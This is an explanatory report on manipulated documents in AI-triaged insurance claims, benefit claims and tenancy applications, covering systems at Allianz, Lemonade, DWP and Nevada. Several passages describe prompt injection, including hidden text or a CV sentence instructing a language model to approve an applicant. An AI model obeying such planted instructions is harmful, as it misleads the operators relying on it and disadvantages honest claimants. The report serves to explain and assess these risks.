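# Manipulated Self-Reported Documents in AI-Triaged Insurance Claims, Benefits and Tenancy Applications

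## What claimants write and how machines read it

People who claim on insurance, apply for state benefits or seek a rented home supply much of the evidence used to decide their case. They describe a burglary, photograph a damaged ceiling, list their symptoms or upload their payslips. Insurers, benefit agencies and landlords increasingly run this material through software, including language models, before a member of staff looks at it, and in some cases no member of staff ever does. Claimants can therefore try to influence the software as well as a human reader. Most don't try to, but the same software processes their documents too and can misread them.

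In this report, a claimant is anyone who claims insurance or benefits or applies for a tenancy, and "applicant" means someone seeking a tenancy. A self-reported document is a statement, form, letter, photo or file that the claimant writes or supplies. A payslip that an applicant uploads is self-reported even though an employer printed it. The same salary figure becomes an issuer-verified record when the landlord gets it directly from the employer. Self-reporting now goes well beyond forms and letters; insurers, for example, pay claimants based on submitted images of damage to their cars or properties, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026).

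### What each claimant supplies and has at stake

An insurance claimant describes the loss and supports the account with photos, invoices and receipts. Health claims involve more documents. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than twenty types that claimants in Singapore and Vietnam submit, including discharge summaries, itemised hospital bills, prescriptions, medical certificates and accident reports. A claimant who lies to get a payout risks losing more than that payout. New Zealand's insurance ombudsman, quoted by RNZ (2025), warned that false information about some items can make the whole claim fail and that a finding of fraud will probably prevent the person from getting insurance in future. FSCL, a New Zealand complaints scheme, handled the case of a man it calls Dilip, who really had lost stock in an aggravated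 robbery. He received nothing because he claimed $7,999.88 for a loss the insurer put at $1,533.50.

Benefit claimants use official forms, letters and online messages to describe their health, household, income or how a job ended. An award may be most of what they live on, so a delay can hurt nearly as much as a refusal.

In France, a 2015 decree limits the documents a landlord may request from a tenancy applicant. Human Immobilier, an estate agency, lists them: proof of identity and address, an employment contract or employer's letter, and evidence of income such as the last three payslips and the latest tax notice. Applicants compete for the same flat, and The Connexion's *French website makes rental paperwork easier for tenants and landlords* links strict letting requirements to the use of fraudulent payslips. The French state runs a free service, DossierFacile, whose operators check an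 applicant's uploaded papers, ask for corrections and then validate the file, as DossierFacile's *Vous êtes un professionnel de l'immobilier* explains. A validated file should give an applicant an advantage over others, although the check still starts from papers the applicant supplied.

### One letter, step by step

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an unusually full account of how it processes claimants' letters. "Whitemail" is, roughly, any post that is not a DWP form, such as a handwritten letter from a claimant saying that her employer has cut her hours and she cannot pay the rent. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* reports that the system processes about 25,000 whitemail documents each day.

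The mail unit scans the letter. Software converts the handwriting into machine-readable text using optical character recognition (OCR), then removes personal data. The remaining text goes to BART, a language model of about 406 million parameters from Facebook's AI researchers. DWP uses a version trained to judge whether one piece of text supports another. The system rewrites each possible label as a sentence, something like "this letter is about financial hardship", and the model estimates the probability that the letter supports it. If the estimate for one of eight vulnerability themes is high enough, the letter's reference number goes on a daily list. Otherwise the letter gets one of nine topic labels, such as change of address. An analytics team assesses the list and passes cases on, and staff can view the scan and decide whether to step in.

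On this route, software processes the claimant's own words twice, once to convert her letter to text and once to classify it. The classifier returns only a label, which staff see before they see her letter.

Insurers' systems often also extract facts from documents. Cheng and colleagues built one at Fullerton Health, a healthcare company, that handles tens of thousands of claims a week from a mobile app. It splits each upload into page images and runs OCR on them. A compact vision-language model, which processes images and text together, finds the title of each page. If the title doesn't identify the document type, a simpler statistical classifier classifies the page by its words. The vision-language model then processes the page again with a written instruction to extract details such as the provider, date and total from an invoice. The system then compares hospital names with a reference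 list and replaces doubtful ones with the closest match.

Across 4,200 documents, the system correctly identified the document type 97% of the time and correctly extracted about 87% of fields. A receipt has four fields in this system, so if errors were independent, only about 57% of receipts would have all four right (0.87 to the fourth power). The real share is likely higher, because errors probably cluster when one blurred photo spoils several fields. Even so, many honest claimants will have a date or an amount on file that they never submitted, unless someone corrects it.

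The system then scores the claim or routes it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes systems that sort incoming claims by expected severity, complexity and fraud risk, then send simple ones to fast settlement, complex ones to adjusters and suspicious ones to investigators. Some also analyse tone and hesitation in the claimant's language to pick out emotionally urgent cases or possible fraud.

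Where a person makes the decision, they may rely on a machine's summary. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imagined Australian customer, Laura, who claims AUD 250 for food that spoiled in a power cut. Separate AI agents check her cover, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. One agent confirms that a storm took place, a fact Laura does not supply, but it cannot confirm what was in her fridge. A last agent summarises the results for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

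### Triage, decision and the queue

Triage sorts cases by urgency, topic, risk or likely outcome before, or instead of, a full human reading. A decision settles whether the claimant gets the money or the home. DWP says its letter scanner only sorts letters and has no influence on entitlement. When an insurer's system routes a small, simple claim to automatic payment, triage and decision are the same step. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

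A claimant's place in the queue can change what happens to them, even where staff make every decision. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has run a predictive model over new disability applications nationwide since February 2008. According to SSA's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the model identifies cases where there is a high probability that the claimant is disabled and where staff can expect to obtain evidence for the claimant's allegations quickly and easily. SSA can approve some of its fast-tracked cases in days instead of months, according to its page *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. If two people with the same illness both eventually qualify, the one whose hospital is slow to send records waits longer.

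Some claimants die while waiting for a decision. *Deaths While Waiting for a Disability Decision* (2025), from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, quotes testimony by a former head of the agency that about 30,000 people died in 2023 with an application or appeal pending. Nobody has shown that the model's sorting caused any of those deaths, and the figure does not show how many of those people would have qualified. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reports that the backlog fell from 1.27 million claims to 830,000 in the twenty months to early 2026. But a late award is worth less to a claimant than an early one, and sometimes worth nothing, so claimants have a reason to care how a sorting system reads their claims even when it does not decide entitlement.

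### Four kinds of manipulation

A forged document is one that someone has invented or altered to state something false or hide its true origin. In *‘Amateurish’ AI images a feature of exaggerated claims*, the UK insurer Admiral described a car given a different number plate so that someone could claim twice. Such forgery used to take skill and often left rough edges or odd shadows, but GDV, the German insurers' association, says AI can now make images, documents and claim descriptions look convincing within seconds.

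A slanted account contains nothing that can be proved false. The claimant chooses words or details for their effect, for example by describing the damp flat as it was in its worst week. Dilip's schedule of losses went beyond slanting, because a figure more than five times the insurer's estimate is a factual statement that someone can check.

Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but a person looking at the page does not see. It can contain keywords meant to raise a score in a system that weights particular words. It can also contain an instruction to a language model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it is assessing as an order from its operator.

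Prompt injection is possible because language models have no firm way to separate an operator's instructions from the text they are given to process. An operator writes an instruction, such as "summarise this claim and rate its urgency", and the application joins it to the claimant's letter in one long input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator's part trusted and the supplied part untrusted. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database can keep commands and data separate by design, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. A sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate may therefore work as a command. David C doubts that developers will ever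 fully solve this problem and advises them to limit what a misled model can do. In experiments, the success rates of injected instructions vary widely.

The risk depends on the type of system. BART, as DWP uses it, only estimates how well a label fits a letter, so an instruction buried in the letter would just be more text to classify. The vision-language model at Fullerton Health takes written instructions alongside the claimant's page, so a claimant could in principle put instructions to the model on that page. Keywords, hidden or visible, are the more natural way to influence a system that only counts and weighs words.

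Claimants can lie without any of these four techniques, for example by submitting a genuine photo to support a false claim. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5839775*, a decision by the UK body that settles complaints against financial firms, a loss adjuster found that photographs of supposedly damaged items dated from before the day of the alleged incident.

### Three borderline cases

A claimant with a true story and weak written English may ask a chatbot to improve their letter. POZ describes a similar service for patients, a free AI assistant from the nonprofit Counterforce Health that helps people appeal denied health claims. The polished letter is not a forgery, because every fact in it is true and the claimant signs it and stands behind it, as they might with a letter a friend had drafted. It becomes slanted if the chatbot makes the story more dramatic, and false if the chatbot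 invents a symptom and the claimant signs without noticing. Even if the facts are unchanged, a triage system that scores tone and hesitation may rank the polished letter differently from the original.

A sharpened photo of real damage is harder to classify. Raising the contrast to make a crack visible adds nothing false, but some AI tools add detail that the camera never recorded and may make the crack look longer than it is. The image then misrepresents the damage, whatever its owner intended. An insurer who examines only the file may find signs of editing in both cases. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2022 case *DRN-3332271*, the insurer UKI had recorded a fraud marker against a couple because of photo metadata, the technical details stored with an image. The ombudsman provisionally concluded that this issue alone did not make fraud more likely than not. The couple said they had already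 lost a mortgage because of the marker.

An invented receipt for something the claimant really owned and lost is a forged document inside a true claim. The definition is clear on this case, though how the law treats the claimant is a separate matter. In practice, it is hard to tell such a forgery from an innocent mistake. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5889886* concerned a claim for over £14,000 of jewellery after a real burglary. One receipt, for a £250 pendant, had appeared in a relative's claim five years earlier, so the insurer cancelled the policy and refused the whole claim. The ombudsman thought a mistake was equally possible, because it made no sense to risk the whole claim for one pendant.

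Miss H, in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, comes closer still to the line. She retyped a builder's quotes into a Word file because the original format looked wrong, and her insurer, Protector, refused that part of her claim as fraudulent. On a strict reading, her file did obscure its origin, because it was presented as the builder's although she had made it. But the sums and the work listed were the builder's own, and she explained this when Protector asked. She also gave Protector the builder's details, and the ombudsman's investigator found no evidence that it had tried to contact him. The ombudsman ordered Protector to reconsider the claim, pay her £500 and remove any fraud markers.

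A call to the builder would have turned a self-reported figure into an issuer-verified one. Such calls do not always settle a dispute. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5724096*, another insurer asked a garage about a disputed invoice, and the claimant replied that the garage's information was inconsistent.

### Two errors and who pays for them

Any system that checks documents can accept a false one or reject a true one. When an insurer accepts a forgery, it pays for the loss, and other policyholders probably do too through their premiums. In benefits, the money comes from public funds. A landlord may end up with a tenant who cannot pay, and an honest applicant may lose the flat to someone with a forged payslip.

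Rejecting a true document harms almost entirely the person who submitted it, who may lose the payout and the policy and still have a fraud marker on file when they next apply for credit. These mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that DWP's own fairness analyses of one fraud-detection model found disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status.

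How many honest people a check flags for each forgery it finds depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all submitted documents that are forged. A DWP tool that flags online messages that may indicate a risk of harm shows the same effect. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* reports that in 2024 the tool caught 79.7% of urgent messages, but only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. DWP expects this for a rare outcome and can accept it because staff answer every message anyway, so a false alarm takes up only a little of their time.

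A forgery check with the same two figures, run on 10,000 documents of which 100 are forged, would catch about 80 of the forgeries and wrongly flag roughly 440 genuine documents. If only 10 were forged, the same check would catch 8 and still wrongly flag nearly 450. Each claimant whose genuine document is flagged then has to prove that it is genuine.

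## How insurers and landlords use AI to read documents

Insurers and landlords choose their own software, and the public learns about it mainly from company websites, reports to investors and a few surveys by insurance supervisors. These sources tend to call all of it AI, although a manipulated document can affect one program but not another.

Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best distinguished predictive from generative AI for US insurance commissioners, according to working papers from their association, NAIC (2026). Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags something, and insurers often use it in claims triage. Generative AI, which includes most current language models, creates new content such as a summary. A typical fraud score is predictive and adds up weighted facts such as the age of the policy, the amount claimed and the number of earlier claims. A forged receipt changes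 that score only through the figures that a person or program copies from it, whereas the receipt's wording and any hidden instructions can also affect a language model.

File forensics checks a file for traces of editing, such as mismatched fonts, and mostly does not assess what the document means. It can catch a forged invoice but not a slanted letter, which contains no such traces. A single claim may pass through all of these programs, and the term "AI fraud checks" in an insurer's advertising does not specify which ones it uses.

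### Allianz and spoiled food

Allianz launched Project Nemo, the system in Laura's example, in Australia in July 2025. It handles home insurance claims for spoiled food up to AUD 500. These claims arrive in large numbers after a storm, when staff are busy with damaged houses, and used to take four days or more to process.

Nemo has a planner that starts the work, five agents that check a claim and summarise the results, and a "cyber" agent that monitors data security. Allianz says the process takes under five minutes from filing to the final human review.

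Allianz has not explained what its fraud agent looks for or whether customers must upload receipts or photos. Nothing the company has described would catch someone who lost AUD 100 of food in a real power cut and claimed AUD 250.

Allianz's descriptions of the human role differ. Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, said of Nemo that "payout decisions are never automated". In an account from March 2026, Allianz wrote more narrowly that the system escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, and did not repeat the statement about payouts. Staff may still approve every payment. If they don't, a false claim that gets past the system is paid without human review. Under either description, an honest claim that looks doubtful should go to a person before it is refused.

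In the same account, Allianz said that claims under AUD 500 now take less than a day instead of about seven, and that 95% of food claims are for no more than that sum. But when Allianz Australia (2026) announced an industry award for the system in April, it still described the system as "piloted in Australia" and wrote of its potential to cut processing times. Allianz does not say in any of these accounts how many claims Nemo has handled, so its scale is uncertain. The company is exploring similar agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage.

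### Pet invoices and car claims

About half of the claims on Allianz's German pet insurance already pass without a human decision. The customer or an agent uploads documents such as invoices. OCR software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the checks are inconclusive, the claim goes to staff. Allianz settles simple claims within a few hours.

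These checks establish that an invoice fits the policy, but not that a vet issued it. Uncertainty in reading a field is also a poor guide to honesty. A forger can supply a clear, well-formatted PDF, while an honest owner who photographs a crumpled invoice in bad light may have to wait for a member of staff to review it.

Allianz defines human-in-the-loop as having designated people who monitor the system and can step in or correct its results. On that definition, a claim can be paid with no person looking at it and still count as having a human in the loop. This is how Janssen could call human-in-the-loop "a core principle across all our AI applications" despite the fully automated pet claims.

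Allianz also uses generative AI to help staff with harder claims. Its Insurance Copilot, launched for car claims in Austria in 2024, answers adjusters' questions about a claim. The adjuster still decides, but a manipulated document could distort an answer and so influence the decision, especially if the adjuster doesn't open the original.

### Lemonade's claims bot

Lemonade is a US insurer that sells home, renters', pet and car cover, mostly through its own app and website. It had about 3.5 million customers in autumn 2026, according to *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026). Customers report losses by chatting with a bot called AI Jim.

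According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, claimants can support a claim with receipts, notes of where and when they bought an item and, in some cases, a police report. Lemonade also asks them to record a video explaining the claim and enter their bank details. At the end of 2025, AI Jim took 96% of first reports without staff involvement, and software handled roughly 55% of claims from start to finish.

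The 55% is a share of claims. The automated share of payouts is probably smaller, because Lemonade pays many simple theft and standard pet claims almost instantly, while some property damage and liability claims take longer. The figure also doesn't measure the use of language models, since a chat interface can run on fixed rules and older statistical models. On a page for customers, Lemonade gives a lower figure of about 40% of claims "handled instantly". The two may be compatible, because the 55% includes near-instant processing. In a March 2025 interview with Claims Journal, *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception*, the company said it handled well over half of pet claims instantly.

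AI Jim passes a claim to staff if it isn't authorized to settle the claim or if it identifies a concern. It chooses the employee by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The employee opens the claim in an internal program called Blender, which shows instructions for the next steps, the customer's insurance history, risk indicators and alerts about suspicious activity. Where possible, Blender also shows whether the policy covers the loss. An employee may therefore see a warning about a claimant before reading the claimant's explanation.

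Lemonade does some of its fraud detection with Forensic Graph, a machine-learning system that looks for links between pieces of data that a person might consider trivial. The company credits it with avoiding millions of dollars in potential losses. That total is hard to interpret because a payment mistakenly withheld from an honest customer also looks like an avoided loss until someone corrects the mistake.

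It is less clear whether the software can refuse a claim by itself than whether it can pay one. In 2021 Lemonade was criticized for a tweet about "non-verbal cues" in claim videos. Lemonade (2021) replied that the phrase referred to face recognition, which flags claims that one person submits under different identities so that human investigators can review them. The company also promised never to let AI reject claims automatically, citing evidence of bias in AI. Yet in its annual report for 2025 it told investors that claims are "often paid or declined through our claims bot, AI Jim, within seconds".

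An innocent explanation may be that the bot declines a claim by applying a fixed rule, for example when the loss is smaller than the deductible (the part the customer pays), and Lemonade may not count such a rule as AI. But a fixed rule can still refuse a valid claim if it receives the wrong figure. If software misread $1,200 on a receipt as $120 and the deductible was $250, the rule would reject the claim without any AI having "decided" to do so.

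Lemonade has a financial reason to automate. It reports that the cost of handling a pet claim fell from $65 to $14, a saving of $51. If a false claim cost it $500 on average (an illustrative figure), the company would come out ahead even if the change let through one extra false claim for every ten claims handled. This is only a rough guide to the incentive, because some of the fall in cost may have come from growth and other improvements. But it suggests that an insurer may knowingly accept more small false claims in return for cheaper handling. The calculation leaves out the cost of the software wrongly refusing honest customers, most of which falls on those customers.

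### What supervisors' surveys count

The largest recent survey is by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU supervisory body. EIOPA (2026), published in February 2026, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries, which represent an estimated 80% of EU premiums according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). About 65% of the insurers were using generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an idea worked.

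EIOPA reported that 64% of uses were internal tools, a category that includes extracting data from invoices and medical reports but also writing marketing copy and computer code. The other 36% were customer-facing, such as chatbots. Some of the internal tools clearly process claimants' documents, but EIOPA's announcement gives no separate share for claims.

Autonomous systems were rarer. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts 84 agentic uses out of 957, or about 9%, mostly in early development. Insurers expected wider adoption in claims and fraud detection within three to five years. Nemo is therefore ahead of most of the European market. A count of uses weights a small trial the same as a system that processes thousands of claims a day, so it is a poor measure of how many claimants are affected.

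The survey found that insurers rely heavily on outside suppliers, buying finished products or building on models that others have trained, and that 27% use pre-trained models without adapting them or connecting them to company data. If several insurers depend on the same model, a manipulation that works against one may work against the others. That would depend on each insurer's instructions and checks, which the survey did not test. Insurers named hallucinations (plausible but wrong outputs) as their main concern, ahead of cybersecurity.

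Mitton and Smith (2026) point out in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that the EIOPA survey leaves out the UK. They also found that insurers had limited willingness to let AI agents act freely, particularly in work with customers.

US surveys use a broader definition of AI. NAIC (2025) reported that 84% of the 93 health insurers in its 2025 survey, in which 16 states took part, used AI or machine learning. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it) and 50% for detecting claims fraud. Both of these figures include companies that were only considering a system.

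NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) explains that the survey also counted generalised linear models, which are statistical formulas that insurers used long before language models existed. An insurer with a conventional fraud score and no software to process claimants' letters could therefore count among the 84%.

NAIC's earlier surveys of car and home insurers did not deliberately include these formulas, so their results are not directly comparable. Hilton reports in *NAIC survey* that 88% of 193 car insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it, and that claims were the most common use. In *NAIC*, Hilton reports that 70% of home insurers used AI or were interested in it. Neither figure is specific to language models.

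AM Best surveyed 152 insurers and managing general agents, which are firms that run insurance business on an insurer's behalf. Only about 20% considered themselves advanced in using AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026). Together, the surveys suggest that most large insurers have some form of AI and many are testing language models, but they don't show what share of claims language models process.

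Supervisors may soon question insurers more closely about their use of AI. The NAIC has been piloting an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a tool for examining how individual insurers use AI. An examiner can ask to see a company's error records, which adoption surveys do not collect.

### Payslips and bank statements

Landlords often screen tenants with several separate products, each of which gives a different kind of result. SafeRent and TransUnion, two US companies, sell scores that estimate the risk of renting to an applicant, mainly from credit and other records. A landlord can decide an application based on such a score even if no software has processed the applicant's payslip.

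Snappt, another US company, examines the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload. Its software looks for signs of editing and gives the landlord a label such as "clean", "edited" or "undetermined". A "clean" label means the software found no edits, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from the employer that the applicant works there. An "edited" label does not show why the file was changed. An applicant who merged several statements into one file or hid an account number might have changed nothing that matters to the landlord.

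Other software extracts the applicant's income. It finds the employer, pay period and gross pay on a payslip, or picks out salary deposits on a bank statement, then compares monthly income with the rent. Both language models and older software that looks for known fields in known layouts can do this. A landlord who sees only a monthly total cannot tell which method produced it.

Extraction can go wrong even when every document is genuine. Suppose an applicant earns $2,000 every two weeks, which is $52,000 a year, or about $4,333 a month. Software that treats two payslips as one month's pay would report $4,000. If the rent is $1,400 and the landlord requires three times that in monthly income, the applicant needs $4,200 and fails because of the software's mistake. Software can also overstate income from bank statements, since transfers from an applicant's own savings may look like earnings.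 People with several jobs or irregular pay are probably more exposed to both errors than people with one monthly salary.

Some services avoid uploaded files by asking the applicant to connect a bank or payroll account, which gives the landlord an issuer-verified record instead.

### What companies leave out

Allianz and Lemonade publish figures for speed, savings and the share of claims they automate. Claims Journal's interview also gives a net promoter score above 75 for Lemonade's pet claims. This measure of customer satisfaction is the share of customers who would recommend a company minus the share who would not. Customers who are paid within seconds are likely to be satisfied, whether or not their claims were honest.

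Error figures are much harder to find. The Fullerton Health team is unusual in publishing its system's accuracy at identifying document types and extracting fields, but even those figures measure how well the system copied information, not whether the information was true. Lemonade warns investors that its AI may lead it to pay or deny claims incorrectly. The warning's heading mentions overpaying claims but not wrongful denials, and the text treats both mainly as a risk to customer satisfaction and revenue. That focus is natural in a document for shareholders, but claimants can learn little from it about how often either mistake happens.

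Allianz appears to measure errors. It says that management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. In its accounts of the Australian and German systems, it does not publish the results or report any test with forged invoices or hidden instructions. The dashboards could also miss successful fraud, because if the agents recommend paying a false claim and an employee agrees, the output matches the outcome.

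Companies have good reason to keep private which forgeries pass their checks, because that information would help forgers. This reason hardly applies to wrongful flags. An insurer could publish how many claims its software held back as suspicious and how many of those the insurer later paid in full, and forgers would learn almost nothing.

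## How benefit agencies use AI to read claims

Insurers can keep their error rates private, but UK government departments must publish a record of any software tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints about refused information requests, set out this rule in a case about DWP. The records follow a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers the model's name, how the department tested it, what staff do with the output and what could go wrong.

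DWP writes the records for its own tools and can be slow to publish them. In *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*, Williamson (2025) found only one DWP record in April 2025, when other sources suggested the department had nine to twelve AI tools. Her article also described the letter scanner, whose record DWP published seven months later.

Freedom of information requests fill some of the gaps, but *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a study of such requests to DWP, found that people who accept the department's first refusal get less information than people who complain to the ICO. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP now withholds details it used to release, even the coding languages it uses. The lack of a record is therefore poor evidence that a tool doesn't exist.

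### The UK letter scanner

DWP's letter scanner handles a large part of the department's post and looks for signs of vulnerability, including a risk of suicide or domestic abuse. About 8 million of the 24 million items DWP receives each year are miscellaneous letters, according to slides by Lianne Anderton, who leads delivery at the DWP team that built the scanner with the consultancy Accenture.

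DWP says the classifier receives no sensitive attributes because the software removes personal data first. That can only be true of details such as names and reference numbers, since a letter about suicidal thoughts is sensitive throughout and the tool would be useless without that content.

For each label, the BART classifier scores the possibilities that the letter implies the label, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "implies", −1 for "contradicts" and 0 for "neither". A standard formula raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "implies" a probability of about 84%. If the threshold were 80%, the letter would go on the daily list for staff. If vaguer wording lowered the "implies" score from 2 to 1, the probability would fall to about 67% and the letter would not go on the list. These numbers are invented,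 as DWP does not publish its thresholds.

DWP does not discuss whether a claimant could influence BART. BART's design suggests that it would not obey an instruction in a letter, because this version learned from pairs of sentences and produces only the three scores. DWP also considered a model that works from written prompts, which would probably have been more vulnerable to planted commands.

Wording can still affect the scores. A claimant who writes that she will lose her home on Friday probably scores higher for financial hardship than one who writes that money has been a bit tight, even if both owe the same rent. Honest people who play down their problems therefore lose out. A planted command might also raise a score, because it contained words related to a theme. Hidden text is less of a concern because these letters arrive on paper and the software works from a scan, from which it can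 extract little that a person couldn't see, apart from very small or faint print.

DWP has published little evidence that the scanner works. During development, the team used at least 15 made-up letters per theme, some publicly available examples, and two real letters with personal details removed. DWP says the model "performed without failure" on this material, which could mean that every label was right or only that nothing crashed.

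Even 15 correct labels out of 15 would prove little, because a tool that missed 18% of letters on a theme would have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right (0.82 to the 15th power). The team also used these documents to set the thresholds and choose synonyms for the labels, so they were not an independent test of the model.

After launch, staff checked the outputs every day, and DWP reports that precision, the share of flagged letters that deserved a flag, improved as the team adjusted the thresholds. Raising a threshold usually improves precision but reduces recall, the share of deserving letters that the tool flags, because the tool flags fewer letters overall, including some that deserve it. DWP says it measured both but gives no figure for either, so outsiders cannot tell how many letters from people in danger the tool misses.

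Staff still handle every letter through the usual process. The scanner does not affect awards, so someone who slants a letter could gain an earlier phone call but no money. Williamson argues that moving some letters forward implicitly moves others back, so the labels would have some effect on everyone else. She also quotes a DWP document, released to the Guardian, in which officials decided that claimants "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". If claimants had never heard of the scanner, few can have written letters with it in mind.

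### Matching medical conditions

People who apply online for Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for those whose health limits their ability to work, type their medical conditions into an empty box. According to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, software matches this text to a list of conditions the department recognises. Another program registers the claim with the closest match. An agent then reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit.

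From July 2020, the software matched conditions by spelling and got 35% of them right. Agents had to correct about two thirds of entries by hand. The software turned chronic fatigue into chronic renal failure, and Anderton's slides show it matching complex PTSD to coma and a torn rotator cuff (a shoulder injury) to termination of pregnancy.

DWP has since switched to a small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The model converts a phrase into a list of 384 numbers, known as an embedding, and is trained to give phrases with similar meanings similar embeddings. The software returns the code of the listed condition whose embedding is closest to that of the claimant's phrase, so it now codes "chronic fatigue" as "fatigue".

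The new version correctly matched 87% of 360 real entries. If the sample was random, the true figure is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of that, so the sample's small size, which Williamson objects to, is less of a problem than how DWP collected it. The entries came from a few hours of extra logging and may not be typical. DWP says a planned further check on live claims is "still outstanding" because operations staff seem content with the accuracy.

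Elsewhere in the same record, DWP gives a higher monthly average of 91.4% and says it constantly reviews this figure. It does not explain how it can calculate a monthly average without the outstanding check. It may count how often agents change the match, in which case any mistake an agent overlooked would count as correct.

Anderton reports 15,000 cases in ten days. If each case lists one condition and 87% of matches are correct, agents would have to catch about 200 wrong matches a day. DWP trains them to check the code against the application and the medical evidence. It considered replacing the free-text box with a drop-down menu, which would have avoided most of these errors. But it feared that claimants who couldn't find their illness on the menu would think they weren't entitled.

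Claimants can do little to manipulate this software through wording alone. If a claimant typed an instruction to it, the software would match the words to the condition they most resembled, and the agent would see the instruction on the form. Stressing severity may not help either, since in Anderton's examples the software reduces "severe asthma" to "asthma". If a claimant named an illness she didn't have, the software would match it as readily as a real one, and only the agent's check of the medical evidence could expose the lie.

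### Urgent messages in Universal Credit

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. Claimants send their case managers about 2 million messages a month through an online journal, and DWP's tool highlights in red those that may indicate a risk of harm. Before the tool existed, specialist staff flagged messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. A cyber-attack took the online platform down for six days, but it was working again by 2 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

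The tool uses logistic regression, which is much simpler than BART. It searches each message for particular words and phrases, each with a weight, and adds the weights of those it finds to a starting value. It then converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). In an example with invented numbers, a starting value of −4.6 gives a probability of 1%. A phrase with a weight of 3 would raise that to about 17%, and a second phrase with a weight of 2 would raise it to about 60%. If the probability passes a threshold, the tool flags the message, and the case manager can remove the flag. DWP considered language models for this task but does not currently use them.

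Section 1 reported that the tool had a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3% in 2024. The true recall may be lower. DWP built the model from 53,635 messages that specialist staff had identified as urgent and about 5.35 million others. Staff had flagged only messages containing certain key words, so an urgent message without them could be labelled non-urgent. If DWP measured recall against labels like these, it left out urgent messages that staff had never flagged, which are probably also the ones the tool is most likely to miss.

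A claimant could trigger a flag by using alarming phrases, whether or not they were true. According to PublicTechnology, case managers read every message anyway, so the claimant would gain little. DWP would also struggle to detect such exaggeration from its statistics, because the tool already produces five or six false alarms for every correct flag, and most of those false alarms presumably come from people who never meant to mislead anyone.

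### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

When someone in Nevada appeals against a decision on unemployment benefit, a state official called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a ruling. Google has built a system for the state's employment department, DETR, that drafts these rulings.

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the design in September 2024. A language model processes the hearing transcript and documents submitted as evidence. It also retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals (retrieval-augmented generation). It then recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee must sign each ruling before it goes out. If the referee disagrees with the recommendation, they revise the draft ruling and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

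The state approved the contract in August 2024. It requires a 90% success rate, meaning state workers must judge nine out of ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. At that rate, the tool would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. DETR wants a somewhat higher success rate.

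When DETR tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it failed to gather information from all the documents in a case. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, said in March 2026 that the agency had fixed both faults, but that teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The second fault is more worrying for an honest claimant, because if the draft leaves out the letter that proves her case, she is no better off than if someone had judged it a forgery.

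Testing on old appeals also reveals little about how the tool would handle text aimed at a language model, because the people who wrote that evidence expected only humans to read it. The tool appears more exposed to such text than any of the DWP tools described here, because it takes in long documents from interested parties and produces free text. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file could in principle influence the draft. Employers also submit evidence and could try this against a claimant. No public account of the tool reports an attempt by either side.

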